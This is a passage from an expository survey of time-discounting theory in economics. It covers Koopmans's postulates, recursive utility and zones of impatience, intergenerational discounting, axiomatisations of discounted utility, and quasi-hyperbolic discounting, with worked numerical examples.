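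Marc Scholten and Read later combined both effects in a discount function for an interval from date r to date t, [1 + h(t^τ − r^τ)^ρ]^(−α/h). It is the generalised hyperbola when r = 0 and τ = ρ = 1. al-Nowaihi and Dhami prove that τ alone determines whether impatience falls, stays constant or rises as an interval moves into the future, and that discounting is subadditive if ρ is at most 1. In *Discounting and Impatience*, Greco and Rago (2023) derive four other families in which the starting date and the length of the interval have separate effects. The axioms require greater patience for later starting dates, although Greco and Rago cite evidence that impatience sometimes increases.

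### The case for keeping transitivity

Without transitivity, present equivalents no longer rank dated outcomes. For the person with the $100, $250 and $200 cycle, $200 next week is worth $170 now and $250 in two weeks is worth $95, yet she chooses the $250 when she compares the two directly. The theory also doesn't determine what she picks when all three are available, since she prefers one of the others to each of them. Someone could also charge her a small fee for each swap around the cycle, until she has paid three fees and holds the option she started with.

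Some economic predictions still hold without stationarity. Ok and Masatlioglu show that in the standard bargaining game with alternating offers, the outcome depends only on how players discount from one round to the next, provided that they foresee their own later choices. Two discount functions that give the next period the same weight therefore lead to the same division, even if they differ over longer delays.

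Errors in valuation may also explain some of the evidence. Suppose people overstate the loss from short delays and understate the loss from long ones, as participants in a study by Enke and colleagues did when valuing shrinking payments that involved no delay. Compounding the reductions for several short delays then gives a lower value than applying a single reduction for the whole period, as in subadditive discounting. The resulting cycles would reflect difficulty with the calculation rather than a stable taste.

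al-Nowaihi and Dhami accept the cyclical choices but deny that the preferences behind them are intransitive. In their account, a person compares two payments by discounting back to the earlier date, so the reference date changes from one comparison to the next. They give an example with payoffs of 1 now, 2 next period and 3 in two periods, whose utilities are 1.41, 2.45 and 3.46. The weights are 0.50 from the next period to now, 0.61 from two periods away to the next, and 0.46 from two periods away to now. She prefers 1 now to 2 next period (1.41 against 1.22), 2 next period to 3 in two periods (2.45 against 2.11), and 3 in two periods to 1 now (1.58 against 1.41).

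For any fixed reference date, her preferences are transitive. But her choices are the same as in Ok and Masatlioglu's formula, with φ equal to the logarithm of the weight for each interval. To distinguish the two accounts using choices between pairs of dated outcomes, an experimenter would have to change the reference date while keeping the payments the same.

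## Koopmans's postulates for streams and the impatience they imply

Koopmans had the person rank infinite streams rather than single payments. In a stream (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), x₁ arrives now, x₂ one period later, and so on.

People do not live forever, but an infinite stream can be compared with its own continuation in a single ranking. Removing the first period from an infinite stream leaves another infinite stream, whereas removing it from a three-period stream leaves a two-period stream, which a ranking of three-period streams does not cover. Koopmans also assumed that a function U represents the person's ranking of streams.

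### The five postulates

Write r for everything after the first period, so that (x, r) gives x now and then follows r. HET Website sets out Koopmans's postulates in roughly this form:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | If U(x, r) lies strictly between a and b, so does U of every stream close enough to (x, r) | Slight changes to a stream do not make its value jump |
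| Sensitivity | U(x, r) ≠ U(x′, r) for some x, x′ and r | What happens in the first period can matter |
| Limited independence | (a) If U(x, r) ≥ U(x′, r), then U(x, r′) ≥ U(x′, r′). (b) If U(x, r) ≥ U(x, r′), then U(x′, r) ≥ U(x′, r′) | The ranking of first outcomes does not depend on what follows, nor the ranking of continuations on what comes first |
| Stationarity | U(x, r) ≥ U(x, r′) exactly when U(r) ≥ U(r′) | Two streams keep their order when both start a period later, after the same first outcome |
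| Best and worst streams | For some streams b and w, U(w) ≤ U(r) ≤ U(b) for every r | Value has a ceiling and a floor, and some stream reaches each |

Continuity depends on how the distance between streams is measured. Koopmans used the largest difference in any one period. A stream that pays $100 a year for a thousand years and then nothing is $100 away from a stream that pays $100 a year forever, so this measure does not make the distant future unimportant.

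Sensitivity excludes a person who cares only about the long-run average. Becker and Boyd point out in *Recursive Utility* (2002) that such a person's ranking satisfies a recursion only trivially, because adding any first period to a stream does not change its value.

If outcomes are amounts of money and more is always better, part (a) of limited independence holds automatically. It adds a restriction when an outcome is a bundle of goods, as Koopmans allowed. For example, it rules out someone who prefers skiing lessons to swimming lessons this year only if she will live in the mountains next year.

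Under stationarity for single payments, a preference between two options stays the same when both are delayed equally and nothing is received during the wait. Under Koopmans's stationarity for streams, it also stays the same when any common outcome is received first. Suppose a person is indifferent between $81 now and $100 in a year, with nothing else in either case. If they receive $50 now, they must then be indifferent between $81 next year and $100 the year after.

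### Deriving the recursion

The postulates imply that

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …)),

where u gives a number to each single-period outcome and V, which economists call the aggregator, combines that number with the value of the rest. The proof, which follows Becker and Boyd, has four steps.

1. Fix any continuation r₀ and define u(x) = U(x, r₀). If u(x) = u(x′), part (a) of limited independence gives U(x, r) = U(x′, r) for every r. The first outcome therefore affects the value of a stream only through u(x).
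2. If U(r) = U(r′), stationarity gives U(x, r) = U(x, r′), and part (b) extends this to every first outcome. The continuation therefore affects the value only through U(r).
3. Define V(a, b) as U(x, r) for any x with u(x) = a and any r with U(r) = b. By steps 1 and 2, it does not matter which x and r we pick.
4. V rises with u by part (a) and with U by stationarity. Continuity of U makes V continuous, and sensitivity ensures that u is not the same for all outcomes.

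In *Remarks on a linearization of Koopmans recursion* (Zdun, 2023), stationarity for every first outcome is enough to give U(x, r) = φ(x, U(r)). Part (a) then lets a single number u(x) replace the outcome x.

### An aggregator that is not a sum

The discounted sum is the case V(u, U) = u + δU, but other formulas can describe the same ranking. For example, if V(u, U) = u × U^δ, with u and U positive, taking logarithms gives ln u + δ ln U, which has the same form as the discounted sum. To show that a recursive ranking does not fit any discounted sum, we therefore need evidence from the ranking itself.

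Suppose Clara values a stream by the steady yearly income that would be just as good for her. Payments range from $0 to $100 a year. If she receives x now and the rest is as good as a steady U, the whole stream is worth x plus 80 per cent of the gap U − x. Large improvements impress her less, so any part of the gap above $50 counts at 10 per cent:

- V(x, U) = x + 0.8(U − x) if U − x is at most 50
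- V(x, U) = x + 40 + 0.1(U − x − 50) if U − x is more than 50

This V is continuous and rises with both x and U, and Clara satisfies all five postulates. She could receive $30 and $20 in the first two years, in either order, followed by a steady income.

| Steady income from year three | Value of $30, then $20 | Value of $20, then $30 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $22.00 | $21.60 |
| $80 | $54.80 | $60.00 |

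One stream pays $30 in year one, $20 in year two and $80 a year after that. The gap between $20 and $80 is $60, so the stream is worth 20 + 40 + 1 = $61 from year two and 30 + 0.8 × 31 = $54.80 from year one. If the first two payments are swapped, the stream is worth 30 + 40 = $70 from year two and 20 + 40 = $60 from year one.

Under a discounted sum, the first two years contribute u(x₁) + δu(x₂) whatever comes later, so no utility function and discount factor can produce a preference that reverses, as Clara's does, when later income changes.

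Economists also have practical reasons to want a more general form than a discounted sum of utilities. Becker and Boyd note that a consumer with a constant discount factor who faces a fixed interest rate tries to save or borrow without limit, unless the interest rate equals her rate of impatience. If households have different discount factors, the most patient one eventually owns all the capital. Recursive utility avoids these results by letting impatience depend on the level of consumption.

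### Zones of impatience

Let x be a better single-period outcome than y, so that u(x) > u(y). A person is impatient at the continuation r if she prefers (x, y, r) to (y, x, r). If she ranks streams by a discounted sum of utilities, the value of the first stream exceeds that of the second by (1 − δ)(u(x) − u(y)). This difference is positive whenever δ is below 1, so she is then impatient at every continuation.

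For recursive utility in general, Koopmans proved impatience only in certain "zones of impatience", which depend on u(x), u(y) and the value of r. The proof uses his result that if we put x in front of any stream again and again, its value approaches the value of receiving x for ever. Putting x in front once must therefore lower the value of any stream worth more than x for ever. If it did not, stationarity would imply that adding more x's would not lower it either, and the value could never come down. Similarly, putting x in front raises the value of any stream worth less than x for ever. Impatience then holds in three ranges.

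- **High continuations.** Suppose r is worth at least as much as x for ever, but (y, r) is worth less than that. Putting x in front of r does not raise its value, so (y, x, r) is no better than (y, r). Putting x in front of (y, r) does raise its value, so (x, y, r) is better than (y, r), and hence better than (y, x, r).
- **Low continuations.** Suppose r is worth at most as much as y for ever, but (x, r) is worth more than that. Putting y in front of r does not lower its value, so (x, y, r) is at least as good as (x, r). Putting y in front of (x, r) lowers its value, so (y, x, r) is worse than both.
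- **Middle continuations.** Suppose the value of r lies between those of the alternating streams (y, x, y, x, …) and (x, y, x, y, …), of which the second is worth more. The pair x, y in front of r does not lower its value, the pair y, x does not raise it, and at least one of them changes it.

When Clara's two outcomes are $30 and $20, these ranges cover continuations worth $30 to $32.50 a year, $17.50 to $20, and about $24.44 to $25.56. The ranges are wider when the outcomes are further apart, so with $90 and $10 they cover $90 to $100, $0 to $10, and about $45.56 to $54.44. With $30 and $20, Clara is also impatient for some continuations outside the ranges, but if the continuation is worth more than about $70.71 a year, she prefers to take the $20 first. The five postulates therefore cannot imply impatience for every continuation.

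Stronger assumptions can. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, applied similar postulates to lotteries over streams and assumed that people maximise expected utility. The aggregator must then have the form V(x, U) = v(x) + B(x)U, where B(x) is a discount factor below 1 that may vary with current consumption. The value of (x, y, r) minus that of (y, x, r) is

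v(x) + B(x)v(y) − v(y) − B(y)v(x) = v(x)(1 − B(y)) − v(y)(1 − B(x)).

The continuation cancels out because both orders multiply its value by B(x)B(y). The difference is positive exactly when v(x)/(1 − B(x)), the value of receiving x for ever, exceeds v(y)/(1 − B(y)), the value of receiving y for ever. Epstein saw this as support for the common view that uncertainty contributes to impatience, although in his theory the attitude to lotteries is what matters, and the result also applies to riskless streams. Zdun studies the converse problem of when an impatient ranking has a representation of this form.

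### Time perspective

Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson looked in 1964 at a different effect of delay. Suppose stream r is better than r′, and the person postpones both by one period, putting the same outcome x in front. Utility has weak time perspective if the difference does not grow:

U(x, r) − U(x, r′) ≤ U(r) − U(r′).

A utility function has strong time perspective if the difference in utility between two streams shrinks when both are delayed by one period and preceded by the same first-period outcome. For example, with a discounted sum and δ = 0.9, streams worth 20 and 10 become worth 68 and 59 after a first period worth 50, so the difference falls from 10 to 9.

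Unlike impatience, this property depends on the scale of U. If we square every value, the ranking stays the same, but the difference grows from 400 − 100 = 300 to 4,624 − 3,481 = 1,143. According to Becker and Boyd, the three economists proved that the postulates always allow some scale on which differences do not grow. A person's choices cannot show that the difference really fades with distance, because the same choices are equally consistent with a scale on which it grows.

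Time perspective does not imply impatience either. HET Website argues from time perspective to impatience, but the argument requires utility to be additive across periods. Clara's scale has strong time perspective, since postponement cuts every difference by at least a fifth, yet she sometimes wants the worse outcome first.

### Whether the postulates assume impatience

According to Becker and Boyd, Koopmans was surprised that his postulates implied impatience, because economists since Böhm-Bawerk had treated it as a psychological trait. Later work traced much of this impatience to continuity. In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) examined what continuity implies for impatience under two notions of closeness. One is Koopmans's, and the other counts streams as close if they nearly agree over a long enough opening stretch, whatever happens afterwards.

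Suppose a person treats all periods equally, in the sense that rearranging the outcomes of finitely many periods never changes a stream's value. Suppose she also prefers any stream that gives more in some period and no less in any other. Then (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, …) and so on are all equally good. Under the second notion of closeness, these streams approach (0, 0, 0, …) as the dollar moves further into the future. Continuity then implies that a dollar now is no better than nothing, which contradicts her preference for more.

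Koopmans's notion blocks this argument, because a distant dollar still leaves a difference of $1, but a subtler argument works. Take two streams, one starting with $1 and the other with nothing, that share a continuation in which every fraction of a dollar between 0 and 1 appears somewhere. In the better stream, we can move 1 cent to the first period, 2 cents to the period that had 1 cent, and so on, until the period that had 99 cents gets the dollar. Rearranging these hundred periods leaves the stream as good as before, but it now differs from the worse stream by at most 1 cent in any period. Finer steps make the difference as small as we like, so by continuity the worse stream is at least as good as the better one.

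Anyone who ranks all infinite streams continuously and always prefers more must therefore favour some periods over others, but need not always favour earlier ones. Someone who weights successive years 1, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, … meets both conditions, yet would rather have a dollar next year than now. Stationarity excludes these weights because it requires her preference to stay the same when both dates move a year later, and she would rather have a dollar next year than the year after. None of Koopmans's postulates states impatience, so he did derive it, but continuity already rules out neutrality between periods and stationarity fixes the direction of the bias.

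One can avoid the conclusion by giving up one of its premises. Becker and Boyd describe a ranking by Svensson that treats periods equally and is continuous under a much stricter notion of closeness, but no utility function represents it. Frank Ramsey's 1928 theory of saving instead ranks only some streams. Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, took the same approach for a growing economy, comparing only paths that approach a chosen long-run path fast enough and treating the others as clearly inferior.

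### When each period is a generation

Ramsey objected to discounting the welfare of future people, which he called "ethically indefensible" and attributed to a weak imagination. Koopmans's postulates can also be applied to a planner's ranking of streams in which x₁, x₂, … are the living standards of successive generations. Readers have often taken them as the definitive case for discounting future generations, but Mitra, quoted in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, describes Koopmans as "quite uncomfortable" with the result.

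Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, object that in a standard model of an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource, any positive discount rate undermines the living standards of distant generations, even when the economy could keep living standards from ever falling. They blame Independent Present, their name for an additional condition that Koopmans used to get from the recursion to the discounted sum. It says that the ranking of streams that differ only in the first two periods does not depend on what happens in later periods. Clara violates this condition. Asheim and colleagues see no ethical reason for it, since a fair division between two generations may depend on whether their descendants will be richer or poorer than they are.

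In its place they propose a condition about sacrifices. If the present generation is better off than all later ones, and remains so after giving something up to raise every later generation to the same higher level, the sacrifice does not make the stream worse. For example, the condition implies that the stream (100, 10, 10, …) is not better than (80, 11, 11, …). A discounted sum with δ = 0.9 and utility equal to living standards violates the condition, because it gives 190 for the first stream and 179 for the second. Egalitarians can accept the condition. So can people who care about total welfare, because in this example the total gain exceeds the sacrifice once there are more than 20 later generations.

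The condition yields another recursive ranking when combined with order, monotonicity, stationarity, a weakened continuity postulate and a mild preference for more. If the present generation is at least as well off as the future, V(u, U) equals U, so the present generation's utility has no effect. If it is worse off, V(u, U) is less than U.

A drawback of this ranking is that (100, 10, 10, …) is no better than (10, 10, 10, …), although the first generation gains 90 and nobody loses. The condition implies that (100, 10, 10, …) is not better than (10.02, 10.01, 10.01, …). The same holds as the increments above 10 shrink towards zero, so by continuity (100, 10, 10, …) is not better than (10, 10, 10, …).

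HET Website uses sensitivity to defend discounting. A planner who added up undiscounted welfare could justify starving one generation for a tiny gain to all later ones, because those gains sum to infinity. With δ = 0.9, a gain of 0.01 for every later generation is worth only 0.09 today. HET Website concludes that a planner must either discount or count all generations equally, and that if all count equally, no single generation counts at all.

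The ranking of Asheim and colleagues is a third possibility. Suppose V is the average of u and U whenever the present is worse off. Starving the first generation to raise all later ones from 50 to 50.01 then reduces the value of the stream from 50 to about 25. This ranking protects a poor generation now without discounting a poor future. The stronger objection is that it gives no weight to gains for a generation that is already better off, even when they harm no one else. Asheim and colleagues prove that no ranking can avoid this defect while satisfying both their condition on sacrifices and even the weakened form of continuity.

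## From Koopmans's postulates to a discounted sum

To derive a discounted sum, Koopmans added to his five postulates the condition that preferences over the first two periods don't depend on what follows, which Clara violates. His derivation had gaps, which Bleichrodt and colleagues closed in 2008 with a theorem that states exactly when a discounted sum represents a person's preferences.

### The seven conditions

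The theorem applies to any collection of streams that includes all the *ultimately constant* ones, which pay the same amount from some date on, like (50, 20, 80, 80, …). As before, r and r′ stand for continuations.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | ≽ is complete and transitive | She can compare any two streams, and her comparisons fit together |
| Sensitivity | (a, r) ≻ (b, r) for some a, b and r | The first period can matter |
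| Ultimate continuity | ≽ is continuous on the streams that are constant after period T, for every T | Small changes to finitely many amounts do not make the ranking jump |
| Constant equivalence | Every stream x has some a with x ~ (a, a, a, …) | Every stream is as good as some steady income |
| Tail robustness | If x ≻ (b, b, …), then (x₁, …, x_T, b, b, …) ≻ (b, b, …) for every large enough T, and likewise for ≺ | A stream that beats a steady b still beats it when b replaces everything after a sufficiently distant date |
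| Initial-tradeoff independence | (a, b, r) ≽ (c, d, r) exactly when (a, b, r′) ≽ (c, d, r′) | Later income does not affect trade-offs between the first two periods |
| Stationarity | (a, r) ≽ (a, r′) exactly when r ≽ r′ | Dropping a common first outcome and moving everything else forward keeps the ranking |

The conditions hold exactly when there are a continuous, non-constant function u and a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 such that the person ranks streams by

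u(x₁) + δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃) + …,

and this sum is finite for every stream in the collection.

The seven conditions imply both impatience and that improving every period improves the stream, so neither has to be assumed. Continuity applies only to finite lists of amounts, so the theorem avoids Koopmans's problem of deciding when two infinite streams are close.

### How the sum arises

Stationarity extends the independence of the first two periods to later pairs of adjacent periods. Putting the same outcome m in front of (a, b, r) and (c, d, r) preserves their order, which does not depend on r, so the ranking of outcomes in periods two and three depends on neither m nor r. Repeating the step covers periods three and four, and so on. W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 that overlapping groups of independent periods combine. For example, if periods one and two are independent of the rest, and so are periods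 two and three, then so are periods one and three, and each period by itself. Every group of periods is therefore independent of all the others.

*Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013, a reprint of a 1960 paper) derives the next step, a theorem about sums, from the geometric result that gave the Thomsen condition its name. The theorem applies to lists of a fixed length, and a stream that is constant after period T can be written as a list of T + 1 amounts. If the preference is continuous, at least three positions in the list matter, and every group of positions is independent of the others, then the person ranks lists by the sum of a separate function of the amount in each position.

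With only two periods, independence would not be enough, because it would say little more than that larger amounts are better. The third period supplies the missing restriction. Suppose someone makes the following trade-offs between two years, whatever she receives in the third:

- A rise from $25 to $36 in year one makes up for a fall from $16 to $4 in year two.
- A rise from $36 to $49 in year one makes up for the same fall in year two.
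- A rise from $25 to $36 in year one makes up for a fall from $25 to $1 in year three.

The rises from $25 to $36 and from $36 to $49 in year one are equal steps when measured against year two. If a sum represents her preferences, they must also be equal when measured against year three, and independence ensures that they are. She finds (25, 16, 25) as good as both (36, 4, 25) and (36, 16, 1), so (36, 4, 25) ~ (36, 16, 1). Independence allows $49 to replace $36 on both sides, which gives (49, 4, 25) ~ (49, 16, 1). But (49, 4, 25) is also as good as (36, 16, 25), since the rise from $36 to $49 makes up for the fall from $16 to $4 in year two. Hence (36, 16, 25) ~ (49, 16, 1), so the rise from $36 to $49 makes up for the fall from $25 to $1 in year three, just as the rise from $25 to $36 does. Counting equal steps therefore gives a consistent function for each year.

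Call these functions V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on. Stationarity makes them multiples of one another. Putting a common outcome in front of every stream does not change the ranking, so V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + … ranks streams exactly as V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … does. Two sums can represent the same ranking only if they differ in unit and level. If the economist sets the levels so that one reference outcome scores zero in every period, each function is δ times the one before, for the same positive δ throughout. Writing u for V₁, the value of a stream that pays a for ever after period T is

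u(x₁) + δu(x₂) + … + δ^(T−1)u(x_T) + δ^T R(a),

where R(a) is the value of receiving a for ever.

It remains to show that δ is below 1. Receiving a for ever is the same as receiving it once and then for ever, so its value R(a) satisfies R(a) = u(a) + δR(a). If δ were 1, u(a) would be zero for every a, contrary to sensitivity. For any other δ, R(a) = u(a)/(1 − δ), so when δ is above 1, steady incomes rank in the opposite order to u. If δ = 1.25 and u(x) = √x, for example, then R(a) = −4√a. The person prefers $1 a year for ever, which scores −4, to $4 a year for ever, which scores −8. But $4 a year for T years, followed by $1 a year, scores 4 × 1.25^T − 8, which is better than $1 a year throughout for every T. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare this to preferring cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread to cake for an infinite lifetime. Tail robustness rules this out, because it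 requires that if $4 for ever is worse than $1 for ever, then $4 for long enough, followed by $1, is also worse than $1 for ever.

Constant equivalence extends the formula to streams that never become constant. Suppose x is as good as a steady income of a, and let b be any income slightly worse than a. Since x is better than a steady income of b, tail robustness implies that, for every large T, the first T terms of the discounted sum have a larger total for x than for the steady income of b. The same argument with incomes slightly better than a gives an upper bound. The discounted sum for x therefore equals the sum for a steady income of a.

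### Why streams determine the discount factor

Raising D and u to the same power leaves choices between single dated outcomes unchanged, but it changes the differences in utility between amounts. For the person with the trade-offs above, a rise from $25 to $36 makes up for the same loss in year two as a rise from $36 to $49, so both rises must add the same utility. Square-root utility does this, with scores of 5, 6 and 7 for the three amounts. Squaring those scores gives 25, 36 and 49, with gaps of 11 and 13, so her trade-offs rule out the squared version.

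Comparing the same change at two dates gives δ. A rise from $4 to $16 in year two is worth as much as the rise from $25 to $36 in year one, which is one step. Suppose that in year one the rises from $4 to $9 and from $9 to $16 each make up for the fall from $25 to $1 in year three, as the rise from $25 to $36 does. Each is then also one step, so a rise from $4 to $16 is worth two steps in year one and one step in year two, and δ is the ratio of the second value to the first, 1/2. The calculation assumes no utility function, and changing the unit or level of u does not affect the ratio. Single dated outcomes don't allow this comparison, because each option leaves every other period empty.

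### Why Koopmans's version forces utility to be bounded

Koopmans assumed that the person ranks every possible stream. If u has no upper limit, some of these streams have infinite value. One example, with u(x) = √x and δ = 0.9, is a stream that starts at $1 and grows by about 23.5 per cent a year, so that each payment is the previous one divided by 0.81. The square root of the payment grows as fast as the discount weight shrinks, so every year contributes 1 and the sum is infinite.

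Koopmans knew unbounded streams were a problem. In 1960 and in a 1972 paper on preference orderings over time, he claimed his result only under a postulate that limits how good or bad a stream can be, and he speculated about dropping it. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that without this postulate, his other conditions still force u to be bounded.

Their argument uses Koopmans's assumption that the values of U, the function that ranks streams, fill an interval. Suppose more money is always better. Any stream with an infinite sum ranks above any stream with a finite one, because one can cut its payments until the two are equally good. There is no best finite-sum stream, since a slightly larger first payment would improve any of them. There is also no worst infinite-sum stream, since a slightly smaller payment in one year would make any of them worse and leave the sum infinite. If both kinds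 existed, the interval would split into a lower part with no highest number and an upper part with no lowest. This is impossible, because the number at the boundary has to belong to one part or the other. Steady incomes have finite sums, so no stream can have an infinite sum, which means that u has a ceiling.

This excludes √x, x and most of the utility functions that economists use. Peter Fishburn had found the same unintended consequence in Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms for expected utility, which also require people to rank every conceivable option.

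Removing only the streams above some best stream or below some worst one does not help, because Debreu's theorem needs every combination of amounts across the periods it covers. The 2008 theorem keeps all these combinations for ultimately constant streams and lets the economist choose which other streams to include. To add a stream, she checks that the person finds it as good as some steady income and that it is tail robust. Both checks compare the stream only with ultimately constant ones, and neither involves u or δ.

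Bastianello and Faro (2020), in *Time discounting under uncertainty*, take a simpler route that stays closer to Koopmans's 1972 postulates. They consider only streams whose payments stay within some limits, which may differ from stream to stream. This excludes streams that grow without limit, but it makes every discounted sum finite even if u has no upper bound. Their continuity postulate uses the second of the two notions of closeness that Diamond examined. It is stronger than Koopmans's, so they do not need to assume monotonicity.

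### Consumption that grows

Economic models often include such streams. Suppose consumption starts at $100 and grows by 5 per cent a year, and δ = 0.96. If u(x) = √x, each year's term is 0.96 × √1.05 ≈ 0.984 times the one before, so the terms shrink and the sum is about 614. If u(x) = x, the factor is 0.96 × 1.05 = 1.008, so the terms grow and the sum is infinite. More generally, for u(x) = x^s with s positive, the sum is finite when 0.96 × 1.05^s is below 1, which means s is below about 0.84.

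With square-root utility, the growing stream is as good as a steady income of about $603 a year, and it is tail robust. For example, it beats a steady $500 a year, so it must still do so when $500 a year replaces everything after a sufficiently distant date, in this case 146 years away. If the switch comes any earlier, the person prefers the steady $500. Tail robustness thus requires only that the importance of the future eventually fades, which can take longer than a lifetime.

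With linear utility, the growing stream is better than every steady income, so it has no constant equivalent and the theorem does not cover it. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that if a person ranks all streams that grow no faster than 5 per cent a year, satisfies the seven conditions, and keeps the same ranking when all payments are multiplied by a common factor, then her utility is a power function with exponent s, and δ × 1.05^s is below 1. In this setting, the familiar requirement that discounting must outweigh growth follows from tail robustness.

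### Other discount functions

Without stationarity, independence across all periods still gives a sum V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + …, but each period may have its own utility function. The functions take the form D(t)u(x) only if they all have the same shape. Charles Harvey's 1986 and 1995 theorems guarantee this with conditions of the following kind.

For the person with the three trade-offs, $36 is the midpoint between $25 and $49 in year one, because the rises from $25 to $36 and from $36 to $49 each make up for the same loss. The condition requires $36 to be the midpoint in every other year too. If she had square-root utility in year one and linear utility in year two, the midpoint in year two would be $37. When every midpoint is the same across years, continuity implies that each V is a multiple of a single u, apart from a constant, and the multiples are the discount weights.

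According to *One-Switch Discount Functions*, Harvey's 1986 theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for ranking finite sequences of dated outcomes by a discounted sum. The paper studies a weakening of stationarity due to David Bell, under which adding a common delay to two sequences can reverse their ranking at most once. Bell had argued that only sums of two exponentials, such as 0.5 × 0.95^t + 0.5 × 0.8^t, have this property. With this example, delaying both sequences by d makes the difference between their values A × 0.95^d + B × 0.8^d, where A and B do not depend on d. This difference has the same sign as A + B(0.8/0.95)^d, which never changes direction as d grows and so crosses zero at most once. The paper adds a second family, (1 + ct)e^(−rt) with c no greater than r, for which impatience increases with delay.

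### Conditions on present values

Bleichrodt, Keskin and colleagues (2015), in *Discounted Utility and Present Value*, replace most of these axioms with a question about present values. The present value of an extra payment is the extra amount now that would be just as good, given what the person already receives in each period. Suppose the person with δ = 1/2 and square-root utility receives $25 this year and $4 next year. An extra $12 next year then has a present value of $11, since (36, 4) ~ (25, 16). If she instead receives $36 this year, the present value rises to $13, since an extra dollar this year matters less to her.

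The formula that represents her preferences depends on what can affect this number. The results below assume weak order, monotonicity, continuity and a fixed number of at least three periods.

| The present value of an extra payment depends only on | She maximises the sum of |
|---|---|
| its size | x_t |
| its size and date | D(t)x_t |
| its size, and what she already receives now and on that date | u(x_t) |
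| its size and date, and what she already receives now and on that date | V_t(x_t) |

Exponential discounting also requires that a person make the same trade-offs between next year and the year after as she makes between this year and next. If she values an extra $12 next year as much as an extra $11 this year when she receives $25 this year and $4 next year, then she must make the same trade-off when both payments are moved a year later. This condition is weaker than Koopmans's stationarity because it concerns only trade-offs between two periods, with everything else held fixed.

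These conditions are easier to explain to participants than most axioms, and a researcher can test them by regressing stated present values on the amounts received in other periods. Bleichrodt and colleagues could not find a convenient condition of this sort for the sum of D(t)u(x_t), which is more general than exponential discounting but less general than a separate utility function for every period. Harvey's midpoints remain the simpler way to derive this form.

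With finitely many periods, these conditions do not imply that δ is less than 1. A finite sum cannot diverge, so a person who cares more about next year than about this year can satisfy them all. Impatience then has to be a separate axiom.

### Continuous time

Harvey and Østerdal (2011), in *Discounting Models for Outcomes over Continuous Time*, derive the integral ∫a(t)v(x(t))dt, where a is the discount function and v the utility function, for outcomes that vary continuously, such as the quality of the environment or a person's health. They begin with streams that are constant on each of finitely many intervals and apply Debreu's theorem to the intervals as if they were periods. They then show that the functions for different ways of dividing time agree, and approximate every other stream from above and below by streams of this kind. An independence condition on midpoints makes v the same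 at all times.

Two of the theorem's conditions require that a better outcome be at least as good when it comes sooner, and that the present not be infinitely more important than any later time. When time has no end, a further condition much like tail robustness ensures that the discount weights have a finite sum. The theorem therefore excludes equal weights for all times and the weights 1/(1 + t), whose sum grows without limit, but it allows 1/(1 + t)². For single payments, these last two discount functions describe the same choices if the utility function is also squared. For streams, they differ because an endless steady income has infinite value under the first and finite value under the second.

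### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

The earlier weights 1, 0.7, 0.63, continued as 0.567 and so on, belong to the quasi-hyperbolic family 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …, with δ = 0.9 and β ≈ 0.78. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this family in 1968, and David Laibson popularized it in 1997. Its discount rate is constant except between the present and the next period, so a natural guess is that imposing stationarity only from the second period on would yield it.

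That is not enough. In 2014, Montiel Olea and Strzalecki, in *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, showed which further conditions are needed. Independence and stationarity from the second period give

u(x₁) + δv(x₂) + δ²v(x₃) + …,

where u applies to the present and v to every later period. The two functions can have different shapes. Take someone with u(x) = √x, v(x) = x/10 and δ = 0.9. To her, $25 next year is worth 2.25, against 5 for $25 now, as if β were 0.5. For $100 the values are 9 and 10, as if β were 1. For $400 they are 36 and 20, so she would rather wait a year even without any increase. Her preferences are stationary from the second period on, but no single β describes them.

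A further condition is needed to make v a multiple of u. One of Montiel Olea and Strzalecki's conditions uses streams that pay one amount now and another in every later period. Let m(x, z) be the steady income that is as good as x now and z forever after. Suppose that x₁ now and x₂ forever after is at least as good as y₁ now and y₂ forever after. The condition requires this ranking to hold when each amount is mixed with the corresponding amount from a third stream, so that m(x₁, z₁) replaces x₁, m(x₂, z₂) replaces x₂, and likewise for y₁ and y₂. If v = βu, the utility of m(x, z) is always the same weighted average of u(x) and u(z), so mixing shrinks the difference in value between the two streams without reversing it. If u and v have different shapes, no fixed weights work for both functions.

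So far β can exceed 1, so the formula also fits people who favour the future over the present. Anchugina (2015), in *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, excludes them with an axiom she calls early bias. Suppose someone is indifferent between ($36, $4) and ($25, $16) in years two and three. If the payments move to years one and two, the axiom requires that person to find ($36, $4), which pays more at the start, at least as good as ($25, $16).

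Anchugina uses a different method to ensure that u is the same in every period. In her framework, each period's outcome can be a lottery. Her main axiom is that mixing two streams with a third, period by period and with the same probabilities, does not change their ranking. Together with monotonicity, this gives a weighted sum of a single u across periods. Stationarity from the second period then makes the later weights fall by a constant factor, and early bias keeps β at or below 1. Requiring stationarity only from some later period T, and early bias before it, gives weights whose rate of decline slows for a few periods and then becomes constant. Experiments by Chark, Chew and Zhong (2015) suggested this pattern.

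The mixing axiom comes from Anscombe and Aumann's theory of choice under uncertainty, where an option gives an outcome for each state of the world and only one state will occur. In choices over time, every period occurs, so someone may reasonably care how the outcomes of different periods fit together. Anchugina herself asks whether the axiom is compelling for such choices. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki avoid lotteries, but their condition on steady incomes is harder to understand.

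### Uncertain and branching streams

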